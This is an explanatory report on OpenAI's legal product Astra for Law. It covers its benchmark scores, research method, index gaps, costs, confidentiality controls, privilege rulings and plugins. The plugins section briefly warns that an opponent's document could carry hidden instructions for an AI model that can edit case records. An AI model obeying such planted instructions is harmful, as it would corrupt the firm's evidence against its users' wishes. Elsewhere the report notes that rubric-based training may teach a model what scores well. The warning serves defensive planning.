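Vals AI listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on the HLAB-Vals leaderboard on November 19, 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Astra for Law was not among the 44 models listed.

| | LAB-AA v1.1 | HLAB-Vals-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Astra for Law, 20.8% | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.08% |
| Plain GPT-6.2 Astra | Second, 15.0% | Twelfth, 16.25% |
| Help with documents | General software only | Harvey's instructions and scripts for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files |
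| Rubric judges | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Penalty for a material hallucination | Task scores zero | None |

Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.08% doesn't show that it is better than Astra for Law. Both tests probably use the same 120 private tasks, but a system can earn credit on HLAB-Vals for work that would score zero on LAB-AA. Harvey's document tools may also prevent some formatting failures.

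Comparing the order of models within each leaderboard is safer, and the two orders differ greatly. Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Vals AI lists as Wonder and Wonder Full, beat GPT-6.2 Astra by more than seven points on HLAB-Vals but lost to it on LAB-AA. This would be expected if the hallucination penalty lowers their scores. Gemini 4 Argon is not in the top 15 on LAB-AA, so Artificial Analysis either did not test it or scored it below 6.4%.

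The lead on HLAB-Vals is also no firmer than the lead on LAB-AA. Gemini 4 Argon finished two and a half tasks ahead of Meta's Muse Ember, which cost 12 cents per task compared with Gemini's $10.55. A firm that cares about cost and has lawyers to check every fact might reasonably consider Muse Ember before either leader.

Harvey has also begun to report LAB scores for models it trains. In late November, it reported 30.3% for a version of Muse Spark Open, another Meta model, that it had trained further. Vals AI had measured 25.00% for the ordinary version, but in a separate run, so the difference may not come entirely from Harvey's training. The 30.3% also cannot be ranked against Astra for Law's score on LAB-AA.

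Harvey's account of its first such model, Tenet, shows how much this kind of training can improve a model. Harvey started with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are free to download, and trained it on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as those in LAB. After each attempt, an AI judge graded the work against a rubric, and the training rewarded the model for meeting criteria and resolving the underlying legal issues, with a bonus for perfect work. Tenet then completed almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points.

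Part of that gain could come from learning what tends to score well on Harvey's rubrics. But Tenet also improved on other companies' legal tests that it hadn't seen in training, so it seems to have learned more than that. Harvey designed its held-out tasks to mirror the practice areas and mix of tasks in the public set, so any developer could use the public tasks to prepare for the private ones without seeing them. OpenAI could have refined Astra for Law's instructions this way. That would be legitimate, but the product might then do better on LAB-AA than on a firm's own assignments, which don't follow the same pattern.

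### Harvey's interests in the result

Harvey, which wrote the tasks, is a customer of OpenAI. The OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI manages with outside investors' money, led Harvey's first funding round in 2022. Harvey can also tell its customers that the models behind its product lead an outside ranking.

But these interests don't all favor OpenAI. A law firm that gets good results from Astra for Law in ChatGPT has less reason to buy Harvey's product. Harvey also now trains its own models on other companies' technology, so it would profit from a ranking in which its models beat OpenAI's.

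The test's history is also some evidence against favoritism. The hallucination penalty in version 1.1 helps OpenAI, but it did not immediately put OpenAI first. In October, Grok 4.7 was leading that version, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The main safeguards are the outside tester and the private tasks, but the tasks aren't fully private. Whenever Artificial Analysis tests an OpenAI model, the instructions and documents pass through OpenAI's servers. When GPT-6 Sol acts as a judge, the criteria do too. The same is true for Anthropic and SpaceXAI, whose models are also on the panel. Nothing suggests that any of them has trained on this material, but the test relies on their not doing so. Harvey also holds the tasks, and it trains models that it scores on them.

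Private tasks are also harder to criticize. Outside lawyers can't check the rubrics for more unsolvable criteria like those Harvey removed, or for demands a good partner wouldn't make. Harvey could let a few lawyers with no ties to either company read the private rubrics under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often they disagree with them.

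## How Astra for Law researches and drafts, and how it scored

Astra for Law answers a legal question by searching an index of US legal sources and writing an answer that cites them. In September 2026 it passed 54.0% of 200 research questions, while the same model with only web search passed 38.7%. The gain is too large to be due to chance. But 38.7% is low for a leading model, and by early November five models from other companies were scoring about 55% on the same test with standard search tools.

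### One question, from the facts to the answer

A public sample question in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* illustrates the work. A Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight chose two trailers from a national manufacturer. A financing company bought them for $85,000 each and leased them to the hauler for 60 months. Four months after delivery, the compressors in both trailers failed. The manufacturer agreed to fix them under its warranty but filed for bankruptcy two months later, and the hauler has stopped paying rent. Its lawyer wants to know whether the hauler can withhold rent and whether the financing company is responsible for the defects.

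At the September launch, OpenAI described legal research with the product as going "from facts to a supported answer". The example below uses the trailer question to illustrate the steps in between, and is not a record of an actual session.

The system must first work out which facts matter. The answer depends on whether this is a "finance lease", a lease in which the owner of the goods only supplies the money, but that term never appears in the question. Virginia's definition depends on who chose the trailers, why the financing company bought them, and whether the hauler received certain information before it signed. Here the hauler got a copy of the purchase contract, which meets the last requirement. That fact appears halfway through a long sentence in the question, and a system that overlooks it can't show that the definition applies.

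The next step is to search for the relevant law. The plain model would search the open web, where it might find leasing companies' marketing pages and law firm blogs along with the law. Astra for Law can search its index of legal sources. A good search would return several sections of the Virginia Code as possible authorities. One defines a finance lease, and another makes the hauler's promise to pay irrevocable once it accepts the trailers. Others exclude the usual implied warranties and extend the manufacturer's warranty to the hauler. The search should also return court decisions that apply these sections.

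The system then has to find the passage that answers the legal question. The section on irrevocable payments covers only a finance lease "that is not a consumer lease", so the system also has to read the definition of a consumer lease, which is limited to individuals leasing for personal, family or household purposes. Court opinions are harder to use because a sentence that seems to settle the question may be the judge's summary of the losing side's argument.

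An authority can be relevant without binding the court. A Virginia court must follow the Virginia Code and decisions of the Supreme Court of Virginia that interpret it. But the leasing sections come from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has enacted in similar words, so a search for those words will find many decisions from other states. A New York case may match the facts better than any Virginia case, but it is only persuasive in Virginia.

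The last step is the written answer. One of the models Vals AI tested concluded that the hauler can't stop paying and that the financing company isn't responsible. It put a short answer first, then an analysis with a section number for each legal point, so a lawyer can check it quickly. It also wrote that the hauler had "operated" the trailers for about four months and had therefore accepted them. The model inferred that use, since the question specifies only that the compressors failed four months after delivery. The inference is reasonable, but acceptance makes the payments irrevocable, so a careful lawyer would ask the client about it.

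An index can supply the statutes and cases, but the model has to decide which facts matter and whether a case binds the court. OpenAI's instructions for legal analysis presumably guide those decisions, but they don't guarantee what the model does. It could still cite an opinion after reading only an extract.

### What the index contains and what it lacks

According to Riley, the index spans more than 230 million URLs and gains new sources every day. It holds US court decisions, statutes, regulations, court rules and the decisions of government agencies. The number of URLs differs from the number of legal authorities because one decision can appear at several addresses and a long statute can take up hundreds. Pages already in the index may not be refreshed daily, so a lawyer should check the official code if a legislature may have changed a statute recently.

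The case law comes from CourtListener, a database run by the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit. CourtListener also holds oral argument transcripts, information about judges, and data from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system (O'Diah, 2026, *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect*). Riley credits CourtListener only with the index's case law, so Astra for Law may not be able to search the filings in a federal case.

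OpenAI has no exclusive right to this collection. O'Diah announced in May that Anthropic's Claude could connect to it, for example to write a research memo or verify citations. In August, Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced a similar connection for Google's legal product and suggested using it to find every split among the federal appeals courts on a legal doctrine. Any research advantage Astra for Law has over those products must come from the other sources in its index, the way it searches, or its instructions.

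The main gaps matter to different lawyers:

| Source | In the index? |
|---|---|
| Court decisions | Yes, from CourtListener |
| Statutes, regulations and court rules | Yes |
| Administrative decisions | Yes |
| Licensed treatises and practice guides | Not among the listed sources |
| Law of other countries | Not among the listed sources |
| Warnings that a later court overruled a case | Probably not |

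Lawyers often begin with a treatise because its author has already sorted the important cases from the rest. Without a treatise, the model has to sort them itself. Firms can connect some licensed services to ChatGPT separately, but those connections are not part of the index.

The index's lack of foreign law is a problem if a user doesn't notice it. A model can answer a question about English contract law from its training, and the answer may look just like one based on the index, so a lawyer should check where the citations lead.

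The most serious gap concerns overruled cases. Lawyers use a citator, a tool that shows how later courts have treated a case, to check whether it is still good law. Free Law Project (2025) was still developing an open-source citator in September 2025. By August 2026 it was offering citation networks, which show the citations between cases. These help, but they don't show whether a later court cited a case to follow, limit or overrule it.

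Riley mentions no warnings about overruled cases when describing the index. Until OpenAI confirms otherwise, a firm should assume there are none and run every important case through a commercial citator. Astra for Law could search for later decisions and read them, but the user can't be sure it did so for each case it cites. A case can also lose its force when the legislature rewrites the statute it interpreted.

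Results from Legal Research Bench suggest that models can reason about whether a rule is still good law, but not reliably. On questions where the answer depends on this or on how a rule has changed over time, the tested models passed 27.3% on average, close to their 28.4% over all questions. Those questions make the issue central, so the risk may be greater on ordinary questions, where nothing prompts the model to check.

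### How Legal Research Bench works

Each task on Legal Research Bench is a question about federal or state law. The system gets tools for searching case law and the web, retrieving documents and reading web pages. It has up to three hours to submit an answer and must support its conclusions. Practicing lawyers wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics, and other lawyers reviewed them.

Each rubric has 1 to 31 items, about nine on average, and experts include only items that a correct answer must contain. An AI judge grades the answer, which passes only if it satisfies every item. Vals AI also reports a partial-credit score, but its main measure is the all-pass rate, for much the same reason as Harvey.

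Harvey LAB-AA, where Astra for Law scored 20.8%, has a similar rule but much longer rubrics. It met 94.4% of the criteria there. A system with that chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass about 60% of questions with nine items. The length of the rubrics could therefore explain most of the gap between Astra for Law's 54% on research and 21% on drafting, so the scores aren't evidence that it is better at research.

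The test covers eight practice areas, and some are much harder than others. The table shows pass rates for the average model, for the best model in each area, and for plain GPT-6 Astra, on which OpenAI built the September version of Astra for Law.

| Practice area | Questions | Average model | Plain GPT-6 Astra | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 49% | 77% | 80% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 40% | 53% | 70% |
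| Civil litigation | 27 | 31% | 41% | 63% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 31% | 33% | 63% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Criminal | 57 | 28% | 30% | 60% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Family | 22 | 16% | 18% | 45% |

Some questions count in more than one area. The test has no separate category for tax, bankruptcy, employment or intellectual property, so it gives lawyers in those fields little direct evidence. Lawyers have reason to expect better results than the overall score suggests in health law and worse results in family law, where plain GPT-6 Astra passed only four of the 22 questions.

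Models did best on questions about how regulations and agency guidance fit together, and worst on those that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. On average, they passed 20.7% of the reconciliation questions, and every model did worse on these than on the rest. For the trailer question, a lawyer could trust a summary of one Virginia statute more than a claim about how courts across the country have resolved a disagreement over it.

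Long answers with many citations are not a sign of quality on this test. The lawyers' model answers average 536 words and cite about six sources, while most AI models write far more and cite more sources. The longest answers don't score best, and they take longer to check.

### The September result

OpenAI tested the September version on 200 questions from the benchmark's private validation set. Riley reports that Astra for Law passed the overall correctness check on 54.0% of them, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone, both at their highest reasoning effort. These percentages are almost certainly all-pass rates, because plain GPT-6 Astra's all-pass rate on Vals AI's leaderboard is very similar, at 39.4%.

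The difference is 15.3 percentage points, or about 15 more correct answers in every 100. That is a relative gain of about 40%, which is easy to misread as 40 more correct answers in every 100. Of every 100 answers, 46 still failed.

A failed answer isn't necessarily wrong from start to finish. It might reach the right conclusion but omit an exception that the rubric requires.

Each system answered 200 questions, so the 15.3-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points if the scores are independent. The true gain on questions like these is probably between 6 and 25 points, and is very unlikely to be zero. This is much firmer evidence than Astra for Law's seven-task lead over the plain model on LAB-AA. OpenAI also seems to have averaged several attempts at each question, since 38.7% of 200 is not a whole number. Three attempts per question would fit both scores.

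The word "validation" is a reason for some caution, because AI developers normally use a validation set to check and adjust a system while building it, and keep a separate test set for the final score. If OpenAI used these questions to refine the legal instructions, Astra for Law would have an advantage on them that it wouldn't have on a law firm's questions. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a firm can avoid the problem by testing the product on its own questions.

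Two other measures come closer to testing the search itself. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases than the plain model did. OpenAI also used a separate, audited set to see how many of the target passages each system found in the right opinions. There the gain was up to 54%. (This 54% has nothing to do with the 54.0% of questions passed.)

These gains are relative, so their practical value depends on how much the plain model found. If it found 50 of 100 reference cases, for example, Astra for Law found 62. A 54% improvement is possible only if the plain model missed more than a third of the target passages, since no system can find more than all of them. That gain was reported as "up to" 54%, so it was the best of several results, and the typical gain was smaller.

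Better retrieval is good evidence that the legal configuration helps the model find the law, apart from any help it gives with drafting. It doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the index or from instructions on how to search.

GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% on Vals AI's leaderboard, where it had a case-law search tool, and 38.7% in OpenAI's test, where it had only web search. If the questions and settings were similar, the small difference suggests that access to case law was not the plain model's main problem. Astra for Law's gain may then have come from a better index than the one behind Vals AI's tool, or from instructions that made the model use search results more carefully.

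The plain model is also a weak baseline. GPT-6 Astra ranks 36th of 91 models on the leaderboard, well behind OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48.1%. Compared with Sol, 54.0% would be a gain of only about six points. Sol processed five times as much text per question as GPT-6 Astra, which may therefore stop researching too soon, and instructions to keep looking might help. But more text isn't always better. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 55.3% at its Max setting while processing less text than GPT-6 Astra.

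### The November claim

For the updated version, OpenAI claimed to be a "top performer" on Legal Research Bench. The phrase fixes neither a score nor a rank, but the leaderboard shows roughly what it would take. These were some of the results on November 5, twelve days before the update:

| Rank | Model | Developer | All-pass rate | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
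| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | Meta | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 54.8% | $6.45 | 31 minutes |
| 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |
| 36 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |

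The leaderboard percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 208 questions, which implies that Gemini 4 Carbon passed 116, the next three models passed 115 each, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 114. The margin of error on each score is nearly seven points, so these five models are effectively tied. A new model would have needed 117 passes, or 56.3%, to take first place outright, but with somewhat fewer it could still fairly be called a top performer.

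The September version's 54.0% would have put it sixth on this list, so before the update Astra for Law did about as well as the best general-purpose models from other companies. This comparison is rough because the September test used 200 questions and OpenAI's own tools. Still, it suggests that a specialized legal product doesn't necessarily do better research than the Claude or Gemini models a firm may already pay for.

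The change of model makes a November score hard to compare with the 54.0%. A leaderboard score would also come from a slightly larger set of questions and perhaps different search tools. To measure the improvement properly, OpenAI would have to run both versions on the same questions with the same tools and effort setting.

The effort setting affects scores here, as it does on LAB-AA. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 55.3% at Max and 40.9% in its other listing, a gap nearly as large as the one between Astra for Law and the plain model in September.

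Muse Spark 1.3 Max matched the leaders at 59 cents and five minutes per question, while the plain GPT-6 Astra cost over $10 and took 25 minutes. A lawyer who will check every authority anyway may find a five-minute answer more useful, because it leaves time to correct the question and ask again.

### Writing briefs

The third test that OpenAI cited, LAB: USCL, covers writing briefs, which are written arguments asking a court to rule for one side. Unlike the neutral answer to the trailer question, a brief for the hauler would have to make the best honest case for withholding rent, even though the statute favors the other side, and address the authorities that the financing company will cite. In the United States, a lawyer must also disclose binding authority directly against the client if the other side has failed to mention it, so a brief can fail because of what it omits even if every citation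 in it is accurate.

OpenAI called Astra for Law a top performer on this test too, but that description doesn't establish who was ahead or by how much. If the test works like Harvey's others, graders check each brief against a list of yes-or-no criteria. This method works well for checking whether a brief cites the leading case, but less well for assessing whether its argument would persuade a judge.

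A litigator who wants to rely on this result should ask Harvey or Grubel how they grade citations, because different methods could rank the same briefs differently. The graders might check only that a cited case exists, or they might read it to confirm that it supports the sentence before the citation. They might also compare the brief with a list of cases that the test's developers expected, so a good authority that isn't on the list could earn no credit.

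Research errors also add up in a brief. Suppose it makes three separately researched legal points, and Astra for Law has a 54% chance of a complete answer on each. If the chances are independent, all three answers will be complete only about 16% of the time. A lawyer would therefore do better to check the research on each point before asking for a draft than to look for gaps in the finished brief, where they can be harder to notice in fluent prose.

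### How AI research compares with lawyers' research

The best-known comparison with human lawyers, Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025, is more than a year old. It tested ChatGPT and three specialized legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, against lawyers from a US firm. Large law firms contributed 200 research questions and reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI.

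Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two graders scored each answer. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and suitability for sharing for 10%.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the specialized products. The specialized products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which fits the idea behind OpenAI's index. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the most recent information, probably because it could search the open web.

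The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, which Vals AI attributes to their grasp of context and judgment in combining sources. They also received fewer zeros. They trailed overall partly because their shorter answers left out elements of the reference answer, though a busy partner might have preferred some of those answers.

The report also says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where they did worse. If these figures were calculated the same way as the overall scores, they would imply an average lead of about 21 points, three times the lead of about 7 in the overall scores. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

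The choice of participants probably favored AI. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the AI scores come only from companies willing to publish them. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders in legal research were also absent. All the lawyers came from a single firm, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the average lawyer.

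It would be a mistake to compare the 80% accuracy of ChatGPT in 2025 with the 54.0% for Astra for Law in 2026 and conclude that OpenAI's legal research got worse. Both tests had about 200 questions and both involved Vals AI, but they measured different things:

| | October 2025 comparison | September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | From large law firms, with the jurisdiction named | From Legal Research Bench |
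| Graders | Lawyers and law librarians | An AI judge, under the benchmark's usual method |
| Credit for a partly correct answer | Yes | No |
| OpenAI product | ChatGPT Team | Astra for Law |
| Lawyers' score | 69% overall | None |

The difference in partial credit matters most. An answer that contained most of what the graders wanted could earn a good score in 2025 but would count as a failure in 2026. The 2025 questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the steps in the trailer example. For these reasons, scoring below the lawyers' 69% doesn't show that Astra for Law performed worse than they did.

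The Legal Research Bench leaderboard lists 91 AI models and no lawyers, so it can't show whether a 46% failure rate is better or worse than an associate's. It could well be better, because the lawyers lost points for short answers in 2025 and would lose more under a rule that fails an answer for one missing item. Vals AI could find out by giving a few dozen of the questions to associates with their usual research tools and grading their answers the same way.

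## Getting access and setting it up for client work

Any ChatGPT Enterprise customer can request Astra for Law, but OpenAI decides who receives it. The cost depends on the customer's contract. OpenAI doesn't train its models on Enterprise data by default, but the firm must do much of the other work to protect client documents, such as preventing one client team from seeing another's files. Courts have only begun to decide whether exchanges with an AI tool are privileged.

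### From request to first use

In September, OpenAI chose the firms that got access. Since November 17, any Enterprise customer has been able to apply, including a company's in-house legal department. A firm that wants ChatGPT Enterprise only for Astra for Law should get written confirmation from OpenAI that it will have access before buying.

1. **Check the account.** A firm on a personal plan or on ChatGPT Business, the edition for smaller organizations, would first have to move to Enterprise.
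2. **Send the request.** A firm can go through its OpenAI account manager or the legal sales team that OpenAI set up for the September launch. Firms outside the United States should ask whether they qualify, because Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*, reported that it was available only there at first, with more countries to follow.
3. **Ask what OpenAI checks.** The only condition in the headline offer is an Enterprise account. OpenAI may also look at who the applicant is and how it plans to use the product.
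4. **Switch it on.** Enterprise administrators have to enable plain GPT-6 Astra for each workspace, according to Enterprise DNA, a business training company. Astra for Law probably needs a similar step. The administrator should also check which reasoning levels lawyers can choose, since the first-place score came from the Max setting.
5. **Set the controls.** Retention, plugins and logging all need decisions before anyone uploads a client's document.
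6. **Choose the right model.** In September, according to Riley, the product appeared in the model menu as "GPT-6 Astra Law". A lawyer who leaves the menu on the plain model works without the legal configuration.

Firms that handle hacking cases or data breaches should test it with some typical questions early on. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and added automated checks that block harmful responses. Those checks could also block the answer to a legitimate question about how an intruder got in.

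Lawyers without Enterprise can still use the plain model. In September, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT Pro offered GPT-6 Astra in ordinary chats, with 50 messages a week for $100 a month or 200 a week for $200 a month. But Pro is a consumer plan, so OpenAI's promise not to train on business data by default doesn't cover it. A small firm that wants this protection without an Enterprise contract could consider ChatGPT Business.

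Software developers were also still waiting for the API version in September.

### What it costs

OpenAI negotiates Enterprise contracts with each customer, so a firm needs a quote. It should ask whether the seat price includes Astra for Law or whether using it consumes credits. OpenAI says Enterprise includes "virtually unlimited messages" on eligible base models, but customers with flexible pricing pay according to a rate card. A legal configuration that works for half an hour on one question may not count as an eligible base model.

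API prices give a rough idea of the underlying cost. At launch, the plain GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Enterprise DNA. A token is about three-quarters of a word. At those prices, reading a 300,000-word deal file once would cost about $4, and writing a 5,000-word memo would cost about 33 cents. The real bill would be higher, because the model may read the same pages several times and its reasoning counts as output.

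Price per token can mislead when models use very different amounts of text. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than earlier models despite its higher token price. Consistent with that estimate, GPT-6 Astra cost about half as much per question as GPT-5.6 Sol on Legal Research Bench, though it also answered fewer questions correctly.

The $7.33 per task that Astra for Law cost on Harvey LAB-AA is a better starting point for a budget. If 20 lawyers each gave it five tasks of that size a week for 48 weeks, the total would be about $35,000 a year. That excludes seats, plugins and the lawyers' review time, which will usually be the largest cost. OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators limit each user's usage and spending, and a firm should set a limit before a pilot begins.

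### Controls for client documents

| Control | What OpenAI offers | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training on Enterprise inputs or outputs by default | Put the promise in the contract and leave any data-sharing option off |
| Human review | None by default for Enterprise use | Ask about exceptions, such as investigations of suspected abuse |
| Retention | Administrators choose how long the workspace keeps conversations | Pick a period that fits its duties to keep client files and evidence |
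| Access by matter | Information permissions, still in design with Latham & Watkins in September | Limit each shared project to the people working on the matter |
| Walls between client teams | Also in design with Latham | Enforce them in its own document system and test them |
| Audit logs | Records of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use, plus compliance data for export | Send them to its own archive and assign someone to read them |

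The words "by default" allow exceptions, so the signed contract matters more than the website. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the no-training default to Enterprise, Business and the API. In older contract terms for government buyers, OpenAI agreed that the customer keeps its rights in its inputs and owns the outputs. It also agreed to use that content only as needed for purposes such as providing the service and obeying the law. A firm should look for equivalent clauses in its own agreement.

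When a lawyer uses Astra for Law inside ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps the conversations until someone deletes them or the firm's retention period ends, then normally removes them within 30 days. The "zero data retention" that OpenAI advertises, under which it doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them, doesn't apply there. It is available only through the API, to eligible customers that OpenAI approves.

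A short retention period can be risky for a firm that expects litigation, because the firm may have a duty to preserve relevant records that automatic deletion could destroy. A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in copyright suits by The New York Times and others. The order covered consumer accounts but not Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

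The separation between client teams is the hardest control to get right. Suppose one team at a firm advises a manufacturer on a secret bid to buy a rival, while another team defends that rival in a lawsuit. The firm has to stop each team from opening the other's documents, usually with an "ethical wall". Limiting who can use Astra for Law doesn't achieve this, because lawyers on both teams may need it.

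A document system that already enforces the wall can help if the plugin searches with each lawyer's own permissions. But once a lawyer copies text from a protected document into a shared project, that system no longer controls who can read it. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one chat to another, creates a similar risk for a lawyer who works for several clients. The simplest solution is to turn memory off for client work and open a separate project for each matter. Before the pilot, someone outside the wall should try to find a harmless test document placed inside it.

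Audit logs help a firm tell a client who put its contract into ChatGPT. OpenAI added logs for administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex to its compliance tools for Enterprise. If the exported data includes conversations, the archive will also hold client secrets and need the same access restrictions as the original files.

OpenAI offers customers some assurance through its SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines its security controls. The report for the first half of 2025 covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for ChatGPT Enterprise. A 2026 report is now available, and the firm should check whether it covers Astra for Law and its search index. An audit of OpenAI won't show whether the firm has given the wrong people access to a project.

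### Client consent

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything the lawyer learns while representing a client, including facts the client never meant as a secret. The main national guidance on AI is still Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer puts the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, because the information could later appear in an answer to someone else. A standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough to get informed consent. In February 2025, the ethics committee for Texas lawyers similarly told lawyers in Opinion 705 to understand how a tool handles confidential information before they use it.

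Since OpenAI doesn't train on Enterprise data by default, the strict consent rule probably doesn't apply to a properly configured workspace. Asking for consent is still wise for sensitive matters, and many large clients forbid their outside lawyers to use AI tools or require them to get permission. A useful notice is specific: "We plan to use OpenAI's Astra for Law to review the contracts in this sale. OpenAI will store them for up to 60 days and will not train its models on them. You may ask us not to use it." The firm would replace the 60 days with its own retention setting.

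The client's consent also can't release the firm from duties to other people. A nondisclosure agreement may limit who can receive the other side's documents, and a court's protective order may do the same for evidence. The firm has to check these for each matter before uploading anything.

### Privilege and litigation

Attorney-client privilege is narrower than confidentiality. It lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a lawyer or party prepares for litigation. If neither applies, an opponent may be able to demand the prompts and answers.

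Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, an executive used the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to work through his defense and later gave the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Privilege failed because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, so the executive could not expect confidentiality. Work-product protection failed because his lawyers had not directed him to use Claude.

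In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, a woman representing herself used ChatGPT to prepare, and the company she was suing demanded the records. The magistrate judge refused to order her to hand them over. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and reasoned that a party gives up work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to let an opponent get it.

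The rulings partly conflict on whether a person who prepares a case alone with a chatbot gets work-product protection, though Heppner had lawyers and Warner represented herself. Neither case involved a law firm using a business product under a contract that restricts what the provider can do with the data. A firm using Astra for Law under such a contract has a stronger position than Heppner did, because lawyers are doing the work and can cite the contract as a reason to expect confidentiality. Judge Rakoff also left open the possibility of a different result if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude. But these are trial-court decisions that don't bind other judges, so it is safer for a firm to write its prompts as if an opponent might read them.

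Clients are probably the greater danger to privilege. Heppner typed some information from his lawyers into Claude, and the judge held that he lost any privilege in it by doing so. A client who pastes a firm's memo into a personal chatbot for a simpler explanation could lose privilege in the same way. Firms should warn clients about this at the start of a matter and offer to explain the memo themselves.

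An opponent in a lawsuit will usually demand records from the firm or its client before going to OpenAI, but government investigators may go to OpenAI directly. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose user data only under valid legal process, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The policy doesn't cover civil litigants. A firm should therefore ask for a contract term that requires OpenAI to notify it of any demand for its data, when the law allows, so that the firm can object in time.

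### What the plugins can read and change

Besides the 26 plugins that connect ChatGPT to vendors' software, Riley counted nine from individual lawyers and legal engineers. OpenAI's announcement named only four of the vendors, and the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi got no answer when he asked for the full list. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives a partial list based on the vendors' own messages.

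| Plugin | What it connects to | What ChatGPT can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | Evidence in lawsuits and investigations | Set up workspaces and organize case data |
| Intapp Celeste | Intapp's business software for professional firms | Search, create and update records |
| Ironclad | A company's contracts | Search contracts and workflows |
| Laurel | Lawyers' time records | Retrieve time entries |
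| CourtListener | Court decisions and related material | Search legal sources |

Relativity and Intapp need more caution than the others because ChatGPT can make changes through them. If it misreads a request and files evidence under the wrong case, someone has to notice and undo it. An opponent's document could also contain hidden instructions for an AI model, and a model that follows them can do more damage if it has permission to edit. A cautious firm will start with read-only access and require a lawyer to approve each change.

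iManage runs the document system in which many firms keep their files, so its plugin may be the most useful for drafting from past work. The firm should ask iManage whether the plugin follows every existing wall, and whether ChatGPT can save new versions or only read old ones.

Thomson Reuters offers two connections. One brings matter information into ChatGPT from HighQ, its software for sharing files and managing matters with clients. The other links to CoCounsel Legal, its AI product for lawyers, and was only a preview in September. A firm that needs Thomson Reuters' licensed research inside ChatGPT should ask for a working demonstration before paying for anything.

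Most plugins connect to software the firm must already pay for. Litera's plugin, for example, works only for customers of its Foundation Cloud product. CourtListener is a cheaper place to start because its nonprofit owner offers free access to its case-law database, though heavy users may have to pay. Clio's research plugin, Vincent, was available at launch only in Codex, which many lawyers will never have used.

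OpenAI's promises about data don't bind plugin vendors. If ChatGPT sends a client's facts to a vendor in a search query, the vendor's contract governs what happens to them, so the firm has to review that contract too.

### OpenAI, Harvey or a rival

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise | The top score on Harvey LAB-AA, with no second AI vendor to pay | No licensed treatises in the listed sources, and dependence on OpenAI |
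| Harvey or Legora | Tools made for legal teams, and a choice of models | Another contract, and dependence on companies that also compete with them |
| Anthropic's Claude | Research scores level with the best, and its own legal tools | More material hallucinations on LAB-AA, at a higher cost |
| CoCounsel Legal | Westlaw's research and a citator, the tool that flags overruled cases | Depends on Thomson Reuters' content and prices |
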